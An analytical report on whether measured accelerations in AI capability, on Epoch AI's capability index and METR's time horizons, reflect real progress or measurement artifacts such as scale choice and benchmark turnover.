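# Measurement artifacts that can make AI progress look faster than it is

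## How the pace of AI progress is measured

Researchers measure AI progress by giving tasks to successive AI models and recording how the results improve. The pace of progress is the improvement per year, and by several measures it has risen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group computes from the results of many tests. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found a further 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on a version of the index that the AI company Anthropic keeps for its own models.

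A measured speed-up in AI progress can have two sources. The models may be improving faster than before, or the method of measurement may produce the speed-up while the models improve at the same rate. For example, if nearly all the questions on a test are about equally difficult, a series of steadily improving models will fail almost all of them for a while and then, within a short period, answer most of them correctly. The scores will rise sharply even though the rate of underlying progress has not changed. A feature of the trend that comes from the method rather than from the AI systems is called a measurement artifact. Judging how much of the recent speed-up is an artifact requires knowing how the two main measures, the index and the time horizon, work.

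### Benchmark scores and the index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA, for instance, consists of science questions of roughly doctoral level, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher who worked on GPQA, described how benchmark scores usually change over time. Models do very badly when a benchmark is new. As developers improve the models, scores rise until they reach 100%, or level off somewhat below it because some of the questions contain errors. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

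Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI points out in its introduction to the index that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. If the questions offer four choices and the models guess, both score 25%. A benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range, and they now pass through that range quickly. A single benchmark therefore covers too short a period to show whether progress over several years has sped up.

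The index is an attempt to join many short stretches into one long one. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together, so that examiners can compare students who sat different exams. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already carried the theory's three main terms (ability, difficulty and discrimination) over to AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks and not to single questions, because for many benchmarks only the average score is available. Their formula is

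score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, determines how sharply the score rises with capability. With a = 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty (C − D = −1) should score 27%, a model at its difficulty 50%, and a model two units above it 88%.

The function σ is S-shaped, so steady gains in capability produce uneven gains in raw scores. Suppose the best model gains one unit of capability every year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty. Its yearly scores will be about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The score rises by 7 percentage points in the first year, 23 in the third and 7 in the sixth. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress had roughly tripled in speed and then slowed to its original rate. If the formula is right, the index removes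 this distortion by calculating C from the score.

A benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply its scores rise with model capability, can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but a model that moves from 145 to 150 should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A sudden jump on ARC-AGI may therefore reflect no more progress than a modest gain on WeirdML.

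Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and a together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, by searching for the values that best reproduce the scores. This is possible because some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one. Their results show how much harder the new one is, which puts models tested on only one of the two on a common scale. The fit uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so it doesn't assume any trend in capability over time.

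The units are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every a. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 means nothing by itself. But according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Critics dispute that the index has this property, and any claim of acceleration on the index depends on it, because a year with a 15-point gain counts as faster than a year with an 8-point gain only if the points are the same size.

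The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say "is of course not the case". For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how models handle images. Still, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks. The AECI also covers models that the company has not released.

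To measure pace from an index, analysts keep only the models that set a new record when they came out and fit a line through their scores. The line's slope is the pace in points per year. To look for a speed-up, they fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes, and let the computer choose the date. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detected breakpoint as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

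### The time horizon

METR chose human working time as its unit because people can picture it, whereas an index point corresponds to nothing outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty, takes eight hours.

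The researchers got these times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human timings and relied on their own estimates. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Rein says they chose the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average.

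Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed at most short tasks and fail at most long ones. To summarise this decline, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the quantity of interest, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.

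Suppose a model solves 88% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. If we use base-2 logarithms, so that each doubling of task length counts as one unit, the curve with h = 60 minutes and α = 1 passes through all three points. The model's time horizon is one hour. Fifteen minutes is two doublings below the horizon, and σ(2) is 88%. Two hours is one doubling above it, and σ(−1) is 27%. On the same curve, the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time, is about 23 minutes. Real curves are flatter than this one. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

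The percentages match those in the earlier index example because the formula is the same, with log h replacing capability and log t replacing difficulty. The index infers difficulty from the AI models' results, whereas METR bases it on how long the tasks take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) regard this external anchor as the key idea of METR's method. They also note that the index, which has no such anchor, can include many more benchmarks but produces numbers that are harder to interpret.

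METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses a few misreadings of time horizons. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor, who doesn't know the project yet.

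### Why the axis is logarithmic

Charts of time horizons nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 15 minutes to 30 is as tall as the step from two hours to four. They use this axis because the horizon has grown by repeated doubling. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the doubling time over the whole period was 196 days with both the old and the new estimates.

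Steady doubling appears as a curve on an ordinary axis but as a straight line on a logarithmic one. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months reaches 30, 60, 120 and then 240 minutes. Each gain is twice the last, so the curve on an ordinary axis keeps getting steeper. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling adds a step of the same height. The line is log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + time/T, where h₀ is the starting horizon and T is the doubling time, so its slope is 1/T.

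"Acceleration" on such a chart means that the line gets steeper because the doubling time gets shorter. If the doubling time falls from six months to four, the horizon doubles three times a year instead of twice, so it grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold, and the line becomes 1.5 times as steep. An upward curve on a linear axis is not evidence of acceleration, because steady exponential growth also produces one.

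Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so the two measures can be compared. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 10 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every six months. Whether a doubling from three minutes to six is as much progress as one from four hours to eight is disputed, as is the size of the index point.

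AI companies also follow a third measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026. But loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so the curve would not show any speed-up that came from that stage.

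### What an error does to the trend

All these measures contain errors. An error in the level of a score need not affect the pace at all, and an error that affects the pace need not produce an acceleration. An invented example shows the difference. Real capability starts at 100 and rises by 8 points a year, and three faulty instruments measure it:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Measured pace |
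|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real capability | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 8 |
| Constant overstatement of 10 points | 110 | 118 | 126 | 134 | 142 | 8 |
| Overstatement growing by 3 points a year | 100 | 111 | 122 | 133 | 144 | 11 |
| Overstatement growing by 3 points a year from year three | 100 | 108 | 116 | 127 | 138 | 8, then 11 |

A constant overstatement makes every model look better than it is but doesn't change the measured pace of progress. Time horizons seem to contain errors of this sort. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Multiplying all horizons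 by 2.3 raises the trend line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues similarly trust their slope more than any single horizon, because if the tasks they picked happen to be easy for AI, all the models benefit together.

The steadily growing overstatement gives a measured pace of 11 when the true pace is 8. Kwa and colleagues probably encountered this kind of error when they computed horizons from SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates, and those for the easiest problems were too short. This lowered the horizons of older, weaker models in particular, which made progress look faster.

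Only the last instrument shows a false acceleration. The pace it measures rises by nearly 40%, from 8 points a year to 11, although the real pace does not rise. An error that has inflated measured progress at the same rate since 2019 may be a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it cannot explain why a trend line bends in 2024. To cause the bend, the error must have started to grow, or to grow faster, at about that time.

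An error that affects only difficult tasks can distort the trend over time, even if it has nothing to do with dates, because it enters the trend when the best models reach those tasks. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the public data could not settle, that METR had stronger people do the harder tasks. If so, their times would be too short, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the measured trend would understate the real acceleration.

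An artifact can also explain only part of a measured speed-up. If the real pace rose from 8 to 12 points a year while a new error added 3, the measured pace would rise from 8 to 15, almost doubling, although the real pace had grown only 1.5-fold. For each suspected artifact, this report will examine whether the error is constant, grows steadily, or began to grow when the measured pace rose, and in the last case, how many points a year it explains.

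## The case that AI progress has sped up

People who think AI progress has sped up usually have one of two accelerations in mind. The first began in 2024 and appears in public data on models from many companies. People usually attribute it to reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The second acceleration began around October 2025, and most of the evidence for it comes from inside one company, Anthropic. People who believe in it credit AI systems that now do part of the research used to develop their successors. Either acceleration could be real without the other, but the first has far more public data to support it.

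### The bend in 2024

The finding that the pace nearly doubled rests on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record on release. Epoch AI compared a single straight line through those 17 scores with two lines that meet at a bend. April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared errors of the 5,000 dates considered for the bend. The line rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

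GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo raised the record by only one point, to 127, in April 2024, but by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. However, the record had also climbed about that fast earlier, from 104 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023. The early scores are very uncertain (the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122). Epoch AI advises caution with scores for models from before 2023, though it found that leaving those models out did not change its conclusions much.

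Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow the data. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using the AIC and the BIC, two standard criteria that penalize each extra parameter and on which lower values are better. The AIC was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two, and the BIC was 50.4 for one and 47.0 for two. By the AIC, the data support the bend 13.5 times as strongly as the straight line, and by the BIC 5.7 times. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random samples drawn from the record-setting models. Two lines scored better in 90% of the samples by the AIC and in about 80% by the BIC. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so the data favor an acceleration, but its size is very uncertain.

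Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons. It started in October 2024, which fits the release of o1-preview well. The April 2024 date from the index fits less well, because it is five months before the release, and its 90% interval (March 2023 to August 2024) ends before then too.

### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues found nearly the same bend with an earlier version of the index, which they had designed partly to give governments and the public early warning of an abrupt speedup in AI progress. Such a speedup might happen if AI systems came to automate AI research. They therefore asked how many months of benchmark scores it would take to detect one.

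The researchers answered the question with simulated data, so they knew the models' true capabilities. In the simulation, capability rises steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises two, four or eight times as fast. Benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. A typical run had 600 models, spread over ten years, and 30 benchmarks. The researchers added random noise, tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and threw out scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two lines to the record-setting models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

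With a moderate amount of noise, a doubling of the pace of progress was detectable within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

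This sensitivity comes with a 38% rate of false alarms, averaged over tests in which the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the odds of a real one only 2.6-fold (1 divided by 0.38). The simulation also assumes that the index's formula is correct, so it can show how random noise causes errors, but not what happens if the formula is wrong.

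Applying the method to real scores from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues estimated that progress sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the estimate fell to about 1.7-fold and the date moved to mid-2024. This is weak confirmation of Epoch AI's later result, since both analyses use largely the same benchmark scores.

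A forecasting exercise in the same paper is stronger evidence. The researchers took the trend up to the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The researchers chose that date because it was the worst possible moment to forecast from, so the exercise shows that the old trend failed at that point but doesn't show that such failures are common.

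### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's December analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. Progress might have been speeding up gradually all along, in which case the date of the bend would mean little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the most thorough public test of the 2024 acceleration, added the comparison with smooth curves.

It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the American AIME competition, and MathArena. The mathematics and WeirdML indexes apply item response theory to individual questions, while the ECI applies it to whole benchmarks.

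To each measure they fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that share a breakpoint | Constant, or changes once |
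| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which starts by fitting each curve to only the early data (for the ECI, up to June 2024) and measuring how far its predictions are from the later scores. It then added the next data point and repeated the process until the data ran out. The researchers decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, a period long enough to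 test forecasting but short enough to allow several forecasts in a series of only a few years.

They also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which models they counted. One version included only the models that set a record on release. Another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. A third had one data point per day, with the value of the best model available that day.

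The fourth version adjusts for a possible artifact of more frequent releases. Suppose real capability rises by 10 points a year. If companies release one model a year, the public record is on average 5 points behind what they could release. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag shrinks to less than half a point. While it shrinks, the record gains nearly 5 points that don't come from faster research. To remove this effect, Epoch AI drew a straight line from each record to the next and took a value from it for every day, as if the improvement had arrived gradually.

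The main conclusions held in all four versions. There was strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the reasoning split was the best curve across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on at least one measure. The test is therefore good evidence that the pace rose, but it does not show exactly how fast progress is now or whether the rise was sudden.

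The jump may also explain why the ECI seemed to bend too early. In its December analysis, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If scores jump in September 2024 and then rise more steeply, the steep line starts above the shallow one, and the two meet only if the steep line is extended backwards. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a three-point jump moves the meeting point back five months, from September to April. Reasoning models can't explain everything, though, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored 132 on the ECI in May 2024, five points more than GPT-4 Turbo had in April.

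WeirdML was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

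Epoch AI built the WeirdML index with almost the same statistical model as the mathematics index, but WeirdML did not accelerate. This suggests that the model does not make every trend appear to speed up, which supports the claim that progress accelerated. The result also narrows that claim, because the three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that tasks without easily checked answers may not have sped up as much. It also uses "reasoning" as shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

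### The acceleration since late 2025

The data behind the April 2026 test cover at most the first six months after October 2025, so they provide little evidence about a further speed-up since then. Early signs of one came from time horizon estimates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. Those figures imply a doubling every two months. Cotra did not take them at face value, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she still concluded that her forecasts had been much too low.

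The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also shortened its timelines. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new models and METR's revised time horizon estimates.

The group made its stronger argument in November, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from these figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive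 version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Such a speed-up would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

On this view, the new acceleration differs in kind from the one in 2024. A new training method gives a jump and perhaps a steeper trend, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep making the trend steeper, since each generation of models would help build the next one sooner. All the forecasters who signed the November update now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will likely become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than lose the AI.

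Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar conclusion using the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, not growth in computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, but took no part in METR's investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

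These sources rely largely on one measurement. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecasts, and Cotra's argument interprets the same report. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative. The AECI also shares the ECI's method, so any fault in that method could affect both. The proposed cause is less certain than in 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first rose in late 2025.

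### Why agreement between measures matters

The case for a speed-up in 2024 rests on the agreement between these analyses rather than on any one of them. The ECI estimates difficulty from AI scores, while the time horizon uses how long tasks take humans. If Epoch AI's method linked new benchmarks to old ones wrongly, the ECI could show a speed-up that didn't happen, but the time horizon would be unaffected. If METR's human times for long tasks were wrong, the time horizon could show a false speed-up, but the ECI would be unaffected. One real change is a simpler explanation than two unrelated errors that appeared within months of each other and pushed in the same direction.

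The speed-up also has a known cause. In the autumn of 2024, developers introduced reasoning training, which rewards answers that a computer can check. That alone would lead us to expect faster progress from about that time, most of all in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI found roughly this pattern in the areas it examined.

This argument is stronger if the measures' errors are independent. Suppose the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index were each only as reliable as the alarm that Ho and colleagues tested. Three alarms with unrelated errors would together raise the odds of a real acceleration about 18-fold, but if the same fault could set off all three, they would raise the odds only 2.6-fold, the same as a single alarm.

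The measures are not fully independent. The mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks, and all three measures follow many of the same leading models and rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reasoning training may have raised scores on such tasks by more than it raised the models' ability. If so, all three measures would have begun to overstate progress in the autumn of 2024. The overstatement would have the same timing as a real acceleration and would be largest in the same subjects. Agreement between the measures is strong evidence of a real speed-up only if they do not share such an error.

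## The case that the measures distort the pace

Some critics doubt that any current measure could show an acceleration, even if many measures agree. Lewis (2026) gives the fullest version of this case in *General capability*. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale on which equal steps stand for equal improvements in AI, so there is no sound way to say how fast AI is improving. Lewis also claims that the tests changed along with the models in 2024, which could have changed the slope of several trend lines at once. This second claim needs its own evidence because it is a guess about a particular year rather than a general point about measurement.

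### Why a rate needs an interval scale

To say that progress sped up, we have to compare the sizes of two gains. We can do this with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which are interval scales. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as big as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and it is still half as big in Fahrenheit, because the conversion only multiplies every reading by one number and adds another (y = mx + c). Any conversion of this kind preserves the relative sizes of gains. An ordinal scale gives only the order of things, so any conversion that preserves the order is equally valid, even if it changes which gain is larger.

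If the ECI is an interval scale, its acceleration doesn't depend on Epoch AI's choice of units. Doubling every score and adding 50 would change the two slopes from 8.3 and 15.5 points a year to 16.6 and 31, but the second would still be 1.87 times the first. If the ECI is only ordinal, that ratio could be almost anything. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies the standard classification of scales to AI, gives a capability score from item response theory as its example of an interval scale. But it also says that a scale's type depends on whether the things measured satisfy certain axioms, and Lewis objects that nobody has shown this for AI capability.

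Raw benchmark scores mostly show which model is better, not by how much. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Lewis points out that such a claim takes two steps, one from the score to the ability behind it and one from that ability to whatever we care about. The ranking usually stays correct even if these relationships are loose, but the relative sizes of the gaps stay correct only if both relationships are nearly exact. They are nearly exact in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, but not in football. We can time how fast Zinedine Zidane ran, but he was not better than other professionals in proportion to his speed.

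### Where the index gets its spacing

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise the results. The same is true of AI models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. So it makes sense to rank models from less to more capable.

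The distances between IQ scores depend on the scoring method. Testers traditionally rank people's total scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because of that curve, and nobody has compared the two gaps in any other way.

In the ECI, the S-shaped curve that turns scores into capability does the same job. Suppose the best models score 50%, 88.1% and 98.2% on a benchmark in three successive years. The size of the two gains depends on which curve we assume:

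| Assumed curve | First gain | Second gain | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (the ECI's curve) | 2.0 units | 2.0 units | Steady |
| Cumulative normal | 1.18 units | 0.92 units | Slows by about a fifth |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 38 points | 10 points | Slows by almost three-quarters |

Data can sometimes settle which curve is right. Lewis notes that chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores can't settle the choice this way because they are too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a clipped straight line, the line fitted their data just as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic).

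This first problem is fairly small, as Lewis says. The curves nearly agree in the middle of the range, and all three would show steady progress if the scores were 27%, 50% and 73%. The index also combines many benchmarks, so a model near the ceiling of one is often in the middle of another. Changing the curve would move individual models but leave the broad picture much the same.

A second assumption does more of the work. The index allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and in steepness, but otherwise gives them all the same curve. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. Suppose instead that each benchmark b has its own rising curve, so that score = f_b(C). Now take any rising function g and relabel every capability C as g(C). If we also replace each curve f_b with one that first undoes g, every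 predicted score stays the same, because

f_b(g⁻¹(g(C))) = f_b(C).

The scores then can't tell us whether C or g(C) is the right scale. They fix the order of the models and nothing else.

Rescaling the ECI can remove the 2024 acceleration without changing any model's rank. If scores up to 127 stay the same and each point above 127 counts as 0.54 of a point, Gemini 3 Pro drops from 154 to about 141.5. The pace after April 2024 then drops from 15.5 points a year to 8.3, the same as before that date. A different rescaling would double the acceleration. Any series of rising records can be turned into a straight line or a slowdown this way.

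Researchers who track children's progress over many years face the same problem. A seven-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same test, so the researchers have to join tests for different ages into one scale. Lewis considers this the closest human parallel to the ECI. Depending on the method of joining, the differences between scores shrink or grow as children get older, so the same children can seem to speed up or stall, and there is little evidence for which method is right. The ECI has less data to work with than these researchers do. A question bank for a human test may have hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has taken only a minority of the benchmarks.

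One could try to avoid the problem by using only benchmarks with the same steepness. A fixed gain in ability would then raise the odds of success by the same factor on every question, much as a 100-point rating lead in chess means about a 64% chance of winning whatever the opponent's level. Lewis accepts that this could produce a true interval scale, but it would measure how well models answer benchmark questions. The second step, inferring general capability from that scale, would be as uncertain as before.

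### Tests that change with the models

We don't know the right spacing. Lewis also claims that the spacing may have changed at a particular time, because people design and choose benchmarks with current models in mind.

He begins with an extreme case, a measure of progress that counts how many times a model takes over first place. If a company releases an improvement as one large upgrade, the count rises by one, but if it releases the same improvement in a hundred small steps, the count rises by a hundred and AI progress seems to have sped up sharply. The measure depends on how the company splits up its releases as well as on how good its models are.

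The ECI doesn't have this exact flaw, but what models can already do affects which benchmarks enter the index. A new benchmark is of little use unless it separates today's best models or is likely to separate next year's, and Epoch AI looks for unsaturated benchmarks, among other things. The benchmarks also changed a great deal at about the time of the bend. Ho and colleagues list 17 that came out before 2024, only one of them in 2023, and 22 that came out in April 2024 or later.

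Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If a growing share of the hard tests measures these skills, the index increasingly measures them too, and models that have improved most at them seem to have improved that much in general. Lewis sums up the idea as "You start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". He cites the newer benchmarks' greater discrimination as a sign that the instrument changed, though discrimination alone would not produce a bend if the index's formula were right.

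The case for a real acceleration relies heavily on agreement between measures. METR rates tasks by how long they take humans, not by AI scores, but its longer tasks also require many correct steps in a row, and its suite combines short tasks with long ones. Lewis suspects that the best models reached the long tasks at about the time the ECI began to include many reasoning tests. If so, both trends would steepen in 2024 for the same reason, and the second would add little evidence to the first.

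The evidence for this is thin, as Lewis says. If the hypothesis is right, newer benchmarks should differ from older ones. They do, but they could also differ if the index corrects for the difference properly. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, which fits the hypothesis because a single benchmark has no mix of tests to shift. It fits equally well with Epoch AI's view that reasoning training helped less on that kind of task. The obvious check would be to recompute the index using only older or only newer benchmarks. Lewis did not do this because, with so little data left, the bend might disappear even if it were real.

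The shift also might not be an error. If multi-step reasoning is most of what people want from AI, an index that gives it more weight may better measure what we care about. It would still be wrong to compare the pace before and after the shift as though the index had measured the same thing throughout.

### What the argument proves

I think the first claim is right as far as it goes, which is less far than it may seem.

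It shows that nobody has established whether equal gaps on the ECI's scale represent equal gains in capability. The 1.9-fold speedup in AI progress is therefore a speedup in index points, and no one knows whether capability itself sped up by 1.9 times, 1.2 times or 4 times. It does not show that real progress was steady, because the rescaling that removes the acceleration is no better justified than the ECI's own scale.

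The argument counts equally against claims that AI is slowing down. Gains on a benchmark shrink as scores approach 100%, so smaller gains aren't evidence that the models are improving more slowly. Even the claim that the ECI overstates the pace assumes a true pace to compare it with. Someone who holds that no true scale of progress exists can call the acceleration unproven, but not false.

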